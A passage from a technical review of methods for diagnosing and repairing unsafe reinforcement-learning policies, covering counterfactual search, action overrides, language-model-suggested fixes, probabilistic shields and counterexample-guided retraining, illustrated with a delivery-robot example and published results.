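N is the number of neurons, Aₘₙ is the correlation between neurons m and n, D(m) is the sum of m's correlations, and d is usually 0.85. A neuron scores highly if it correlates strongly with other high-scoring neurons.

For a taxi that had to finish two jobs, the most important inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs done. Pruning them lowered the probability of success from 1 to 0.25. Gross and Spieker take this to mean that the taxi picks one of the four possible destinations at random. But the pruned network always makes the same choice for the same input, so the taxi more likely drives to one fixed destination, which is right for a quarter of passengers.

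For finishing one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and, again, the number of jobs done. Pruning all three lowered the probability of success to 0. The number of jobs done cannot have contributed to that drop, because it stays at zero until the first job is finished and pruning an input only replaces it with zero. It probably ranked highly because the analysis used only 12 states, and in such a small sample an input that changes once can appear strongly correlated with many neurons. The two-job analysis is more reliable because it used 206 states.

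Correlation takes little computation and can suggest which inputs matter, but pruning those inputs and checking the policy again shows whether they do. Pruning some low-ranked inputs as well would have made the test stronger. If that also reduced the probability of success, the ranking would be a poor guide to which inputs matter.

### The smallest change that flips a decision

When one decision looks suspicious, a developer may want to know what would have changed it. Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search for the answer by altering the state itself. They measure the distance between two states as

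d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − xⱼ′| over numerical features + the number of categorical features that differ

so moving a taxi by one cell or changing the passenger's destination each counts as 1. Starting from the state in question, a breadth-first search tries all changes of size 1, then further changes one step at a time, and continues only through states where the policy picks the same action. These states make up the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The search needs only the policy's answers, so it works for any type of network.

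For the original robot, the dry fork and the icy fork differ only in their surface and lie in the same robustness region. This gives the same diagnosis as pruning, that the network ignores ice, but doesn't require rebuilding the chain. For the repaired robot on ice, changing the surface to dry is a minimal counterfactual.

The size of the region is harder to interpret. As Elashkin and Grumberg trained a taxi policy, the region for a state where the taxi should pick up its passenger shrank from nine states to three, because picking up is right in only a few situations. The region for a state where the taxi should drive south grew from one state halfway through training to 125 at the end. In a small grid world, they call an agent's decision to move forward brittle because it would have turned almost anywhere else. A region of two states would be a good sign for a pickup, so the developer has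 to know which kind of decision it is.

Elashkin and Grumberg point out that the agent may never be able to reach some of the altered states. A developer with an environment model can check whether an altered state is in the induced chain. If it is, the flip shows how the policy really behaves there. If it isn't, the flip may still matter when a sensor could report that state by mistake, and the developer can use the model to calculate how much harm the error would do.

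## Overriding unsafe actions without changing the network

The quickest way to repair a policy is to leave the network unchanged and override its bad actions. A small program between the network and the robot passes on the network's action in most states and replaces it in a few. The developer can read the whole repair as a short list of replacements and undo it by deleting the list.

### Replacing actions and checking again

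Action replacement can start from the states in a counterexample. For the robot, the only choice in the smallest critical subsystem is the one at the icy fork (s2). The developer forces "slow" there, rebuilds the chain and checks it again:

| Overrides | Crash probability | Smallest critical subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.13 | s0, s2, crash |
| slow in s2 | 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.19 | s0, s2, s3, crash |
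| slow in s2, charge in s3 | 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038 | none |

The first override makes the robot more dangerous because it exposes the network's mistake in s3, a state missing from the original chain. The second counterexample contains s3, and forcing "charge" there brings the robot within its limit.

This loop always succeeds if some policy meets the limit and the developer always forces the safest action, meaning the one with the lowest Q value. If a counterexample contained only states where the robot already takes the safest action, the safest policy would make the same choices there and produce the same crashing runs with the same probabilities. It would then break the limit too, which contradicts the assumption that some policy meets it. So every counterexample contains at least one state that still needs an override, and the loop ends after at most as many rounds as there are states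 with a choice.

The rounds in between can still be worse than the original policy. A developer can avoid this by judging each action on the assumption that the current policy, rather than the safest one, chooses the actions that follow. This is policy iteration, a standard algorithm for MDPs. The first round changes "push on" to "charge" and slows the robot on the dry fork, but it keeps "fast" on ice because the crash probability there is 0.25, compared with 0.4 for going slow. The overall crash probability falls to 0.124. In the second round, going slow on ice is the better choice, and the overall probability falls to 0.032. The crash probability never rises from one round to the next, but the developer has to query the network in states that the robot does not yet reach.

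The override program also has to recognise the state while the robot is running. Without a surface sensor, it could not distinguish the icy fork from the dry one and would have to force "slow" at both, which is safe but makes every trip slower.

### Asking a language model for the replacement

A model checker can find the safest action, but it does not explain to a non-expert why that action is better. In 2024, Gross and Spieker asked a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, for both an action and an explanation. They tested it on a cleaning robot that must handle dirt, slippery floors, blocked rooms and a limited battery. They had kept this environment private, so it could not have been in the language model's training data.

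For each case on their list of final mistakes, Gross and Spieker described the environment to a language model and asked it what had gone wrong. They then forced the actions it suggested and checked the policy again. As a baseline, they forced the network's second-ranked action.

| Failure | Original policy | Model given a description in words | Model given PRISM code | Network's second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
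| Running out of energy | 0.603 | 0.406 | 0.422 | 0.660 |
| Charging wrongly | 0.018 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Changing rooms wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Idling wrongly | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.050 | 0.000 |

For three of the four failures, the network's second choice worked as well as the language model, because a single different action can correct these mistakes. In Energy, the harder case, the second choice raised the failure probability from 0.603 to 0.660. The network ranks its actions by expected reward, so its second choice may be no safer than its first. The delivery robot has the same problem on ice, where its second choice is "slow" and leads to a crash probability of 0.19.

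Gross and Spieker conclude that PRISM code is a poor input for the language model. But on the energy problem, the code did almost as well as the description in words, so the conclusion depends mainly on the idling result. The wording of the description made a bigger difference. A description written for the energy problem lowered the failure probability to 0.265, compared with 0.406 for the general description used in the table.

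The failure probability is still high after the repair, at 0.265. The method changes only the last decision before a failure, but a battery usually runs down over many steps, and by the last one there may be no good action left. Gross and Spieker don't report the lowest failure probability that any policy could reach, so it is hard to say how much further a better repair could have reduced it.

They also read the first 44 explanations for the energy failures and judged about three quarters of them correct, meaning that both the explanation and the proposed action were sensible. They acknowledge that this judgement may be subjective. Checking the policy again catches bad actions, but not bad explanations attached to good actions. A developer who relied on such an explanation could draw the wrong lesson about the rest of the policy.

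### Testing explanations against exact answers

In August 2026, Gross and Spieker tested three language models, using a model checker instead of personal judgement. They used seven small environments and up to 20 cases for each type of question, favouring cases they expected to be difficult.

The reasoning model, Qwen3.5, passed 85% of the tests and the mid-sized Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, compared with 51% for random answers. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed 43%, but on randomly chosen cases it passed 55%, about the same as guessing. Its below-chance score therefore seems to come from the choice of difficult cases.

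For action replacement, the most relevant question is which action is best. Averaged over the seven environments, Qwen3.5 answered it correctly about 79% of the time and Gemma 4 31B about 76%, compared with 33% for random answers. Accuracy varied widely by environment. Qwen3.5 was right every time in three of them but only 25% of the time in a job-scheduling task, where random answers scored 30%. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is accurate in one environment will be accurate in another.

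Using a correct answer as an override can also make a policy less safe. The model checker scores each action on the assumption that every later action is optimal, so the correct answer at the robot's icy fork is "slow", the override that made the robot more dangerous. The tests measure whether a language model understands the environment, which a good explanation requires, but not whether it can explain what a particular network will do next.

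### Shields and their thresholds

An override list covers the states that a developer has already examined. A shield instead applies a general rule to block actions that are too risky and substitute permitted ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields that enforce a formal specification during and after an agent's training. The early shields were designed to rule out violations altogether, which is impossible for the delivery robot because it has some risk of crashing whatever it does.

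Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, developed a version that tolerates some risk. It uses the lowest achievable crash probabilities, V(s) and Q(s, a), from the analysis of avoidable risk. There are two main ways to set the threshold:

- An absolute threshold c allows action a if Q(s, a) ≤ c.
- A relative threshold δ, between 0 and 1, allows action a if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s).

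The shield allows only the safest actions when δ = 1 and blocks nothing when δ = 0. Another relative version allows an action if the gap Q(s, a) − V(s) is small enough.

An absolute threshold of 0.10 has this effect on the robot's riskier actions:

| Action | Q | V | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast on the dry fork | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 | allowed |
| fast on ice | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 | blocked |
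| push on in s3 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.38 | blocked |

The shielded robot goes fast on the dry fork, goes slow on ice and charges in s3, so its crash probability is 0.038. The shield blocks both bad decisions at once, so it avoids the intermediate result of 0.19. A relative threshold of δ = 0.5 gives the same policy.

The absolute threshold can be set too high or too low. At 0.30, the shield would allow the robot to speed on ice, and the crash probability would stay at 0.13. At 0.03, it would block both speeds on the dry fork and leave the robot with no permitted action. A relative threshold always leaves at least one action, but where the lowest achievable risk is zero, any δ above zero blocks every action that carries risk. On Frozen Lake, this would keep the agent in the top row forever.

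*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes post-shielding, in which the shield replaces the network's choice if it is unsafe, from pre-shielding, in which the network chooses from a list of permitted actions. If the network ranks its actions, a post-shield can use the highest-ranked permitted one. Unlike the second-choice baseline for the cleaning robot, the shield checks the replacement's risk before using it.

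At its strictest, a shield determines every important decision. The one Gross used while training the sepsis network replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly selected optimal one. If a hospital kept such a shield permanently, the network could only choose between equally good treatments.

### How far ahead a shield looks

Computing an action's risk over the whole future takes too long in large models, so many shields consider only a fixed number of steps. If that number is too small, a shield can increase the risk. Suppose the robot with the broken charger has a shield that computes risk only for the next step, with a threshold of 0.10. On ice, the shield blocks "fast" because of the immediate 0.25 risk and allows "slow" because a crash can't happen in the next step. The robot then has to keep going, and its crash probability is 0.19, compared with 0.13 without a shield.

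In 2018, Jansen and colleagues found a similar weakness in a shield that looked ten steps ahead in Pac-Man. Against one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. Against three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to avoid being surrounded.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the lookahead more systematically. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy reached an unsafe state with probability 0.401, the same as without a shield. With 100 steps or more, the probability was 0. In another environment, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, extending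 the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced the probability of reaching an unsafe state from 0.471 to 0.015, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

Brorholt and colleagues use an adaptive shield, which starts without knowing the transition probabilities, estimates them from the agent's experience and recomputes its decisions every 1,000 episodes by default. The estimates are ranges. If the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30% and the threshold is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. A cautious shield may block a safe action for lack of data, which can prevent the agent from ever collecting the data that would show that it is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random.

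When no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others that are almost as safe. The agent can then keep acting, but the threshold no longer limits the risk. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the shield used this fallback most of the time, and the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes despite a threshold of 5%.

### Why a threshold in each state does not enforce the overall limit

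The robot's threshold of 0.10 is twice its safety limit, but it works because the robot reaches ice on only 40% of its trips and the shield happens to block both serious mistakes. For the robot with the worn tyre, going fast on the dry fork has a crash probability of exactly 0.10, so the shield still allows it, and the total crash probability of 0.068 is over the limit.

Setting the threshold equal to the limit does not always solve the problem, because small risks can add up along a run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, where at each step the agent can take a safe action or one that fails with probability 0.1. The limit for the whole run is also 0.1. A shield that evaluates each step separately allows the risky action every time, because the agent could still choose the safe action at every later step. An agent that always takes the risky action fails with probability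 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

Once the network is trained, the developer can check the shielded policy. A shield with a fixed threshold considers only the current state, so the network and shield together still form a memoryless policy, and a tool such as COOL-MC can build its Markov chain. If the result is over the limit, the developer can tighten the threshold and check again.

That result covers only one network. A developer who updates the network often would prefer a shield that keeps every possible policy within the limit and never interferes with a policy that already meets it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always do both.

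Suppose the delivery robot's crash probability must not exceed 0.125. A robot that speeds only on the dry fork crashes with probability 0.038, and one that speeds only on the icy fork crashes with probability 0.124, so both policies meet the limit. A robot that speeds on both forks exceeds it, with a crash probability of 0.13. On any single trip, the shield observes the robot at only one fork and has no information about what it would have done at the other. Allowing speeding on both forks therefore lets the unsafe policy through, while blocking it on either fork interferes with a safe policy.

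Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield gives each trip a risk budget equal to the limit minus the lowest achievable probability. Each decision uses an amount of the budget equal to its gap multiplied by the probability of the path leading to it. For the robot, this amount is the same as the decision's avoidable share. With a limit of 0.05, the budget is 0.05 − 0.032 = 0.018. Going fast on the dry fork uses 0.006, so the shield allows it. Going fast on ice would use 0.092 and pushing on would use 0.152, so the shield blocks both. But with a limit of 0.125, the budget is 0.093. The shield then allows speeding at either fork, and the robot can exceed the limit.

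A pessimistic shield assumes that the robot would behave as badly as possible on every path it did not take. This guarantees that the robot stays within the limit but can be very restrictive. At a limit of 0.05, the shield would make the robot go slow on the dry fork even though the extra 0.006 would not exceed the limit.

The constructed shield is probably the most useful version for a developer with records of past runs. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one at a time, adding each only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. For the robot with a limit of 0.05, it would add "fast" on the dry fork, which would make the worst case 0.038, but reject "fast" on ice, which would raise it to 0.13. The order of the records can matter. With a limit of 0.125, the shield would allow speeding at whichever fork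 came first in the records and reject it at the other.

In a power-management benchmark, an agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 0.479. A simple threshold on the gap blocked none of its actions at any of the three limits that Heck and colleagues tested, so the probability stayed at 0.479. With a limit of 0.05, the constructed shield reduced the probability to 0.050 and allowed 84.8% of the agent's actions, compared with 77.1% for a shield that permitted only the safest actions.

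The constructed shield can also begin to allow new choices while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it did so during a run, it could permit speeding on ice during an icy trip and speeding on the dry fork during a dry one. Each decision would look acceptable separately, but the policy as a whole would exceed the limit of 0.125.

### Shielding only the states that need it

Jansen and colleagues point out that an agent may need a shield in only a few critical situations. In their 2018 warehouse experiment, a forklift had to deliver packages without hitting other vehicles, and they shielded only the crossings closest to the exit. On average during training, 16% of runs succeeded with no shielded crossings, 31% with two and 71% with eight. Shielding more than eight made little further difference.

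Jansen and colleagues chose which crossings to shield by their position. A developer with a checked model could use counterexamples instead. They would shield the states in each counterexample where the policy has a choice, check the shielded policy, and repeat until no counterexample remains. For the robot, this shields the icy fork in the first round and s3 in the second. The dry fork never needs a shield, so the owner can set a strict threshold without slowing the robot on dry roads.

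This also saves computation if the tool calculates the risk separately for each state. Jansen and colleagues calculated it this way for their largest Pac-Man maze, which took about 269,000 model-checking runs and five and a half hours. However, the developer still has to consider other states to calculate the risks of the listed ones. For example, the developer can't show that going slow on ice is safe without the value of charging in s3.

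If the developer stops adding states to the list too early, the shield can be worse than none. With only the icy fork on the list, the robot's crash probability is 0.19. A list can also become incomplete when the network changes. Suppose the original network had charged in s3. The developer would have shielded the icy fork after the first counterexample, and the next check would have given a crash probability of 0.038, leaving no reason to add s3. If a later version of the network pushes on in s3, the crash probability with the same shield is 0.19. A shield that covers every state would block the new mistake, but a developer who uses a shorter list has to check the policy again after every update.

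### Rules for controllers without a Markov model

Computer networks are usually too complicated for an exact Markov model, so Hè and colleagues search for avoidable failures by simulation and emulation. Their system, ReGuard, then turns these failures into rules that correct the controller while it runs, without retraining it.

ReGuard marks a state as risky if the learned controller lost a lot of performance in that run and the best conventional controller did better from that state. It also records whether the learned controller was too aggressive or too cautious. It uses these examples to learn rules that combine simple thresholds, such as high packet loss and unusually long delays. When a rule applies, ReGuard makes the controller's action slightly more or less aggressive; otherwise, it leaves the action unchanged.

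Unlike an override list, these rules can apply to states that the search never visited. Hè and colleagues found that the rules also improved performance in difficult scenarios that other search methods produced. But a rule can also apply where the controller was doing well, so they tested the protected controllers under normal conditions and found that performance stayed the same or improved slightly.

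The first set of rules closed 85% of the performance gap for a video-streaming controller, 80% for one that manages network congestion and 79% for one that distributes jobs among servers. ReGuard then searches for failures in the protected controller, because the worst failures can hide others. The robot's mistake in s3, for example, was hidden until the developer corrected its behaviour on ice. After each search, ReGuard learns a new set of rules from all the examples collected so far, which avoids conflicts between old and new rules. Two more rounds brought the remaining gaps close to those under normal conditions.

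These figures measure lost performance in difficult scenarios, not the probability of failure. Without a model of how often such scenarios occur, an operator can't use them to show that a controller keeps that probability within a limit such as 0.05.

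## Retraining or editing the network with counterexamples

Overrides and shields leave the faulty network in place, so another program has to supervise it whenever the robot runs. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) notes that the supervising program can need far more computation than the network, and that frequent switching between the two can hurt performance. A developer can avoid both problems by changing the network itself.

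Most methods for retraining or editing a network with counterexamples check the policy, extract a counterexample if it fails, change the network's weights so that it behaves differently there, and repeat. Some use probabilistic counterexamples, and others use single failed runs.

### Why the loop may never finish

Changing a weight can affect the action in every state, unlike an override, which changes it in only one. Suppose the robot's network has only two outputs and picks the one with the higher score. The first output means "fast" at the forks and "charge" in s3, and the second means "slow" at the forks and "push on" in s3. The second score minus the first is −3 at the dry fork, −1 at the icy fork and +1 in s3, so the robot goes fast at both forks and pushes on in s3, as in the trained policy of the earlier sections.

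The first counterexample is the icy crash. Suppose training responds to each counterexample by adjusting one constant, which the network adds to the second score in every state:

| Round | Constant | Dry fork | Icy fork | s3 | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | fast | fast | push on | 0.13 |
| 1 | 2 | fast | slow | push on | 0.19 |
| 2 | −2 | fast | fast | charge | 0.13 |

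After round 1, the counterexample runs through s3, so training lowers the constant until the robot would charge there. The lower constant makes the robot go fast on ice again, so the next check returns the original counterexample and the cycle repeats forever.

No value of the constant works, because it has to be above 1 for the robot to slow down on ice and below −1 for it to charge. A developer who keeps both counterexamples and trains on them together will notice this and change another weight. With the constant at 2, lowering the weight of the low-battery input by 4 changes the score difference in s3 to −1 and does not affect either fork. The robot then slows down on ice and charges, and its crash probability is 0.038.

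The loop is guaranteed to end in the idealised case where every counterexample is kept and each new network differs from each of them in at least one choice, as any successful repair must. No rejected policy can then return, and a finite MDP has only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state (eight for the robot). But gradient training may fail to meet the stored conditions even when some setting of the weights would meet them. The guarantee also gives no useful limit on how long the loop takes, since a model with 1,000 two-action states has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such policies.

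Networks with continuous inputs have no such finite list to exhaust. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) studies when the loop ends for these networks. Its counterexamples are single inputs that produce a forbidden output, and they involve no probabilities. The paper proves that the loop always ends for linear models and for single neurons, as long as the requirement is linear and each counterexample is the worst violation available. The worst violation then lies at one of the finitely many corners of the set of permitted inputs.

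For whole networks, the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that it ends for bounded inputs, which are the usual case.

They also showed that the choice of counterexample matters even for a very simple model. Suppose the output is θ − x, where θ is the only weight and x is an input between 0 and 1, and the output must never be negative. The repair should keep θ as close to 0 as possible, so the correct answer is θ = 1. A checker that returns the worst violation, x = 1, leads to this answer in one step. A checker that returns arbitrary violations might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest violation, so θ never gets past 1/2.

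In their experiments, though, Boetius and colleagues found no practical harm from using arbitrary violations. For the larger networks, which classified digits and issued aircraft collision-avoidance advice, repair was usually faster with a checker that stopped at the first violation it found. Searching for the worst violation often reduced the number of repair rounds but made each round slower.

### Practising inside a counterexample

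Retraining can also fail because the agent gets too little experience in the states that matter. Suppose the robot's policy is stochastic, going slow on ice with probability p and charging in s3 with probability q. Its crash probability from the icy fork is

0.25 + p(0.15 − 0.38q).

As long as q is below about 0.39, going slow more often makes a crash more likely, so training for safety alone would teach the robot to speed up. A robot that rarely goes slow also rarely visits s3, so it gets little practice at charging. Training can therefore stay stuck even though a much safer policy exists.

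Ji and Filieri's method gives an agent extra practice in dangerous situations. Its counterexamples are probabilistic, but they come from an MDP built from the agent's experience and may contain actions that the current policy would not take. This can make them more useful for practice. If the robot has visited s3 while exploring, a counterexample that runs through s3 can teach it not to push on from there, even before it starts going slow on ice.

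The agent starts with no information about its environment. It alternates between learning online by acting in the real environment and practicing offline in small simulations.

To build the MDP, the program treats every state the agent has visited as a point with coordinates such as position and speed. It then looks for the smallest set of boxes that covers all the unsafe points. A box may also contain safe points, up to a share of 5% in three of the experiments and 15% in the fourth. The edges of the boxes divide the space into regions, which become the states of the abstract MDP, and the recorded runs supply the transition frequencies. When the agent discovers an unsafe point inside a region labelled safe, the program splits that region.

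Repeated splitting could produce too many regions for the solver, so the program merges neighbouring regions that have the same label and, for each action, nearly the same transition probabilities to the safe and unsafe parts of the space. On a grid with 3,200 cells, merging left 30 abstract states. It mostly affects safe areas, so the model keeps more detail close to known dangers.

The agent uses a Bayesian test to decide when to switch from exploring to practising. After each online episode, the test updates a probability distribution over the agent's true failure rate and computes the odds that this rate exceeds the limit. Practice begins when those odds pass a chosen threshold. Ji and Filieri set the threshold to 1, so the rate must be more likely than not to exceed the limit, and they required at least 50 episodes before each decision. If the test starts with all failure rates equally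 likely and the limit is 0.2, ten failures in 50 episodes trigger practice, but nine do not. The test restarts after each practice phase because the agent's behaviour has changed.

To generate practice runs for the agent, the solver extracts several near-minimal submodels that break the limit, using blocking clauses to make them differ. Each submodel fixes one action per region. The simulator samples the next region from the submodel's probabilities, then searches the records for a real transition between the same two regions and replays it to the agent. If it finds none, it discards the run. Reaching an unsafe region ends the run with a penalty.

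The agent learns from these replays with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Call it W(s, a), since Q stands for a crash probability elsewhere in this report. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

W(s, a) ← (1 − α) W(s, a) + α [r + γ max W(s′, a′)],

where α sets the learning speed and the maximum is over the actions in s′. Suppose the robot on ice values "fast" at 0.8 and "slow" at 0.6, and let α be 0.1 and the penalty −1. One practice crash lowers "fast" to 0.62 and a second lowers it to 0.458, so the robot now prefers "slow".

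These values no longer estimate the real risk, because the submodels always lead to an unsafe state, whereas a robot that speeds across real ice crashes a quarter of the time. Practice in the submodels teaches the agent to avoid the danger, and later online experience corrects how strongly it does so.

The maximum in the update helps with the robot's paired mistakes. If practice in s3 makes "push on" look worse than "charge", the update uses the value of "charge" as the value of s3. A crash that a better choice in s3 would have avoided therefore doesn't lower the value of "slow".

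### What Ji and Filieri proved and measured

Ji and Filieri claim that, with enough exploration, the share of safe states that the abstraction wrongly labels unsafe falls below any chosen bound, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. They also claim that if some policy with the highest possible reward also meets the limit, the agent eventually converges to such a policy.

The second claim applies only when the reward already agrees with the limit. With the crash penalty of 40 from the first section, for example, the policy with the highest reward speeds across the ice and breaks the limit. Online learning would keep raising the value of "fast" while practice kept lowering it. Ji and Filieri acknowledge that the values may oscillate like this and that the agent would still eventually converge to the unsafe policy.

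Their argument also relies on the convergence of Q-learning with a separate table entry for each state and action. Q-learning with a neural network has no such general guarantee, for the same reason that the robot's shared constant caused problems.

The 2023 experiments used two tabular agents and two neural-network agents. In two of the tasks, a discrete grid and a hybrid grid with continuous positions, the agent had to visit two goals in order. The other two tasks were an 8×8 Frozen Lake and a rover crossing Martian terrain. The safety rates below are averages over ten training runs.

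| Environment | Learner | Target safety rate | Ordinary learning | With counterexamples | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete grid | table | 0.80 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91.3% |
| Frozen Lake 8×8 | table | 0.65 | 0.339 | 0.443 | 30.7% |
| Hybrid grid | network | 0.80 | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25.4% |
| Mars rover | network | 0.80 | 0.681 | 0.775 | 13.8% |

Practice improved safety in every environment. It also slightly raised the average reward in three of them, but the rover's average reward fell from 0.947 to 0.86.

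The 40.3% figure in the paper's abstract is the average of four relative increases in the rate of safe behaviour, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in safety violations. Without the discrete grid, the average is 23.3%. The unsafe rate fell by 39%, 16%, 31% and 29%, or about 29% on average.

All four rates are below their targets, but they don't show whether the finished policies keep to the limit, because they were measured during exploration. They cover early episodes, before the agent had discovered any dangers, and random actions that a finished policy would not take. On the discrete grid, the agent needed no more practice after the first 1,000 episodes. A developer could settle the question for Frozen Lake by building the induced chain of the final policy, since the environment's slip probabilities are known and it has only 64 cells.

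The method therefore suits someone who wants fewer accidents while an agent learns. There is less evidence that it can repair a finished network, because only two of the experiments used networks and none started from a trained policy.

### Keeping a safe policy in reserve

Zhou and Li get a stronger guarantee by always keeping a safe policy once they have one. They work on apprenticeship learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations without being told the reward, and they use the probabilistic counterexamples described earlier.

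The learner assumes that the hidden reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, such as the distance to certain landmarks. It summarises any behaviour by the vector μ, which holds the expected discounted total of each feature along a run. There is one such vector for the expert, one for each policy and one for the runs in each counterexample. The learner then chooses the reward weights ω to make the smallest value of

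ω · [k(μ_expert − μ_π) + (1 − k)(μ_π′ − μ_cex)]

as large as possible, where π and π′ are policies that have already passed the check and "cex" is any stored counterexample. The first difference favours imitating the expert and the second favours staying away from known failures. At k = 1, only imitation counts.

Each choice of weights gives a reward, and policy iteration computes the best policy for that reward from scratch. If the policy breaks the limit, the learner stores its counterexample and moves k halfway towards a lower bound, which starts at 0. If the policy stays within the limit, the learner adds it to its reserve, raises the lower bound to the current k and tries again from k = 1. If k gets within 0.00001 of the lower bound before another policy does so, the learner stops and returns the reserve policy closest to the expert.

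This loop always ends, because k has a limited range and moves by more than a minimum amount. The result always meets the limit in the model if the developer supplies one safe policy at the start. In the worst case, the learner returns that policy, which might be to never leave the starting cell.

On the 8×8 grid from the earlier section, where plain imitation entered the unsafe area with probability 82.6%, the method reached 19.0% under a limit of 20% and 4.2% under a limit of 5%. Zhou and Li also tested it on a cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, using an MDP estimated from sampled data:

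| Limit | Checked unsafe probability | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| none, imitation only | 0.491 | 165 |
| 0.30 | 0.172 | 121 |
| 0.25 | 0.093 | 136 |
| 0.10 | 0.072 | 136 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004 | 83 |
| safest policy | 0 | 8 |

Lowering the limit from 0.30 to 0.25 gave a policy that was both safer and better at balancing. That policy would also have met the 0.30 limit, so the search doesn't always find the best safe policy. In another test, a car had to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley without breaking speed limits near the top. Under a safety limit of 0.20, the final policy broke the speed limits with probability 0.049 but never got out of the valley in the time allowed.

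Zhou and Li avoid the problem of shared policy weights by solving the MDP again for each new policy, so the MDP must be small enough to solve. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) retrain a network instead. Their agents see only part of the state, so the network is recurrent, which lets it retain information from earlier observations.

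Such a network is hard to model-check directly, so Carr and colleagues query it for a probability distribution over actions for each observation and check the resulting policy. They can add a few memory states to the model where the policy needs them. The guarantee applies only to this extracted policy, not to the network, which may output a different distribution the next time it receives the same observation.

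Their counterexamples are probabilistic, though not minimal. A state is critical if the probability of violating the requirement from there exceeds a threshold, and a decision is critical if it can lead to a critical state. For each observation with a critical decision, they use a linear program to look for better action probabilities, treating the current risk of each next state as fixed. The same probabilities must suit every state with that observation, so a robot without a surface sensor would have to use the same ones at both forks.

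If no single choice suits all these states, Carr and colleagues generate new runs from the critical states and retrain the network on them. The linear program accounts only for local effects, so the policy as a whole may not improve. No algorithm can solve every problem of this kind with partial observation. The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds or when progress becomes too slow.

In the 2019 experiments, an agent had to cross a grid without hitting fixed or moving obstacles. On a 4×4 grid, the network-based method took 23 seconds to produce a policy that succeeded with probability 0.82. With two memory states, it took 47 seconds and reached 0.91. PRISM-POMDP, a solver for such problems, reached 0.93 but took 17 minutes, and it ran out of memory on the 5×5 grid. The network-based method reached 0.95 on a 30×30 grid with about four million states, which took seven hours. On one 6×6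 grid, Carr and colleagues tracked the number of critical states, which fell as the probability of success rose.

### Retraining on single failing runs

Many developers have a simulator but no MDP to check. *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization* (Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, 2021) searches for failing runs by varying the test conditions, such as the mass of a pole or a lander's starting speed. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how safe the outcome is under each set of conditions and uses it to choose the next test. Each counterexample is a single failing run, with no probability attached.

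One repair method finds the first unsafe state in each failing run and trains a separate helper policy to act correctly from the states just before it. The method then uses the helper's actions to update the original network in small steps. The researchers considered letting the helper override the original network instead, but expected this to change the behaviour more and reduce reward more.

One study compared the updated network with three policies trained from scratch: one with penalties for unsafe behaviour, one on failing runs alone, and one on a mixture of failing and ordinary runs. On a simulated two-legged walker, testing found 45 failures in the policy trained with penalties, 145 in the one trained on failing runs alone, 41 in the one trained on the mixture, and none in the updated network. The policy trained on failing runs alone had lost the ability to handle ordinary situations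 and failed in ways that the original policy had not.

The updated network also had no failures in the cart-pole and lunar-lander tasks. The result for the fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, is unclear. According to the text, no failures remained in any task, but the table lists 89 for the pendulum, the same number as for the policy trained with penalties. The 89 could be a copying error.

A result of zero means that 200 targeted tests found no counterexamples. Like ReGuard's tests, these favour difficult conditions, so a developer can't compare their results with a limit on the probability of failure. Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta note that their method gives no formal guarantee. *Counterexample-Guided Policy Refinement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Gangopadhyay, Dasgupta and Dey, extends the approach to several agents and also uses counterexamples found in testing.

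Fuzz testing is another source of failing runs. It automatically varies a program's inputs to provoke failures, and each failure is again a single run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) is about this method. Tappler, Könighofer and others used fuzz-testing data for both training and repair in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024).

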